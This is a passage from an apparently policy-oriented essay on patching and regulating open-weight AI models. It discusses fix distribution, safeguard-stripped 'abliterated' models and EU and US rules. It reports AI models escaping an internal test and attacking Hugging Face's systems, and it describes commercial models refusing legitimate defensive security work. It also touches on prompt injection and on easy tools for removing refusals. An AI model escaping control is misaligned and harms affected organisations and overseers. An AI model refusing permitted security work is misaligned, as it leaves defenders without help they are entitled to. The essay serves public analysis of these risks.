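where x is the list of numbers entering the layer, Q(W) is the compressed version of its original weights, and BA is the adapter at full precision. Rounding never touches the fix, although the developer should still test the combination because it trained the adapter to work with W. The compressed file also has a new hash, so the developer's signature no longer matches, and whoever made the copy has to sign it.

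Hosts can act fastest, since a host could replace Heron's weights for its customers overnight. But some customers will have tested their products on the old version and will ask to keep it, because a repair may alter other answers. Baseten's service on Microsoft's cloud lets a company's administrators restrict specific models, so a cautious company could block the old Heron for all its staff. The service stores no prompts or responses, which is good for privacy but would prevent Baseten from checking which customers someone had already attacked.

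The developer doesn't know who runs Heron on private machines and can only hope that they read its announcement. Even fixes for ordinary software can go uninstalled for years. OpenSSL's developers released a free fix for Heartbleed on the day they announced the flaw, but nearly three years later the search engine Shodan still found almost 200,000 vulnerable services online. Installing that fix was much simpler than replacing the weights of a fine-tuned model.

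The table gives invented figures for three months after the release.

| How people run Heron | Share of all use | Share of that use with the fix | Protected share of all use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, through a host | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Compressed copies on private machines | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Original model on private machines | 10% | 40% | 4% |
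| Total | 100% | | 59% |

The result depends heavily on the share of use that goes through hosts, which is unknown. If hosts accounted for only 20% of use and the other three groups grew in proportion, the total would fall to about 40%.

Partial coverage still helps against prompt injection. An attacker who plants a command in a public code library usually can't tell which version of Heron will read it, so protecting 59% of use removes about 59% of the targets. A misuse safeguard with the same coverage would achieve much less, because an adversarial user can choose a version without it.

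### Models with their safeguards removed

Developers struggle to distribute repairs, but modified versions that remove safeguards spread easily. In May 2026, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 such "abliterated" models, compared with about 600 in 2024. The number has since passed 8,000. Free tools now automate the process, which can take a few minutes. Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice, which sells protection against such models, says a $400 laptop is enough to run one.

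The count probably includes many compressed copies of the same modified model, so the number of distinct models is smaller. But it omits modified models whose names don't contain the word, as well as any that people keep private or share elsewhere.

Hugging Face sometimes removes models. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. It evidently doesn't remove models just because their refusals have been stripped out, since a search of its site returns thousands of these "abliterated" models. Taking them down would deter casual users but not determined ones, and security researchers who use them openly would lose a convenient source.

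The company could do more for cooperative users without removing anything. It could add a warning and a link to the repaired version to the page of a model with a known fault, and show the same warning on the pages of listed derivatives.

Some hosts sell access to models without their safeguards. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers GLM-5.3 this way, through a web page or directly to other software. The company says its customers are defenders who need to imitate attackers, but it has not yet introduced robust identity checks. Once one host offers such a model, the cost of running a large model no longer protects against casual misuse.

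### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Supporters of open weights rely heavily on the example of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack on its systems. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had carried out the attack after escaping from an internal test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Commercial models had blocked the work because the log contained real attack commands. GLM-5.2 helped staff reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the analysis did not send the stolen passwords in the log outside the company.

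This is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model that no supplier can restrict. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* gives a similar example, in which a software team asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do security work on its own program, OpenWorker, and both refused. Suppliers could reduce the problem by verifying their customers' identities and relaxing the limits for security teams, but a company would still have to send the supplier its attacker's data.

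Hugging Face describes using the open model to investigate the attack. Some accounts overstate the model's role, such as Mint's report that it enabled the company to repel the attack. Hugging Face also says that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it mentions no repair to GLM-5.2 in its account. The incident supports the fourth premise but provides little evidence about whether many teams fix the faults in open models.

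Attackers can use the same models. Defenders have some advantages in cybersecurity because they can scan their own code and repair what they find before releasing it. They lose these advantages when they are slow to install updates. GLM 5.3, for example, built attacks on Firefox from fixes that had not yet shipped. *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (Tucker, 2026) quotes security professionals who expect to be racing to find and patch holes "forever". Whether open models help defenders more than attackers therefore depends on how quickly each organisation can act on what a model finds. A bank with a large security team may benefit, while a small hospital with old software may become easier to attack.

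Amodei's main objection concerns biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines, as the best case for defenders. The vaccine timeline supports his argument. Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days of the virus's genome being published, but regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines only about 11 months later, after trials and while manufacturers were still building up production. A better model would have saved little of that time, because design was already fast.

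An attacker would also face practical obstacles, including laboratory work that a language model can't do. Nobody has firmly established how much current models help novices overcome these obstacles, and Amodei presents his concern as a question for testing. The letter's signatories don't mention biology. Their security arguments are all about cyberattacks or faults in AI systems, so even if they are right about those, they haven't shown that broad access to a model with dangerous biological knowledge would help defenders more than attackers.

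The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but argues that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. This is a good objection to limits on cyber skills, because governments and well-funded criminals can get those skills in other ways. The objection is weaker for biology, where delaying a small group without expert help could matter a great deal.

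### Who is responsible for a modified model

The EU's AI Act puts most duties concerning a general-purpose model on its provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the European market. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training a model of K3.1 Pro's design on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ calculations. If K3 took as many, the threshold would be about 6 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning K3 on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ calculations, one hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

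Almost nobody who repairs or strips K3 would therefore become its provider, and Moonshot would remain responsible for the original. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, so Moonshot would have to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

A company that builds a modified model into a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, and sells it under its own name counts as the provider of that system and has to meet the Act's requirements for it. The same applies to a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system someone else made. The Act therefore gives these companies a reason to install fixes, but puts little pressure on a volunteer who removes K3's refusals and uploads the result. Lowering the computation threshold would impose the same duties on that volunteer and on a university group that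 published a repair. Lawmakers who wanted to treat the two differently would need a rule based on what a modification does.

New EU product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They can make a manufacturer liable for damage caused by missing security updates if providing them was within its control. They exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Courts will have to decide how the rules apply to a company that publishes corrected weights but can't install them.

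In the United States, the debate in 2026 has focused on Chinese models. In July, the White House was considering limits on access to them, according to Semafor, and Mint reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that copy American models through distillation. According to Lawfare, the administration's turn against these models is regrettable because they help defenders with work that American models refuse to do. Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

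Such a ban could also make fixes harder to deliver. American hosts would have to stop serving Chinese models, so more of the remaining use would be on private machines, which are the hardest to reach. Companies like Perplexity and Microsoft would have less reason to repair models that their customers weren't allowed to run. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would catch some faults before release, when the developer can still correct every copy, but it wouldn't help with models already public. He acknowledges that it would have to apply worldwide, including in China, to be effective. Neither proposal would require hosts to install fixes by a deadline, although hosts are the only group that a regulator could easily identify and that could act quickly.

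Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting overseas access to advanced models, including some unreleased ones, but have announced no final policy. Existing copies would keep working under such limits. But if the limits covered updated versions of older models, foreign users would lose access to the original developers' fixes.
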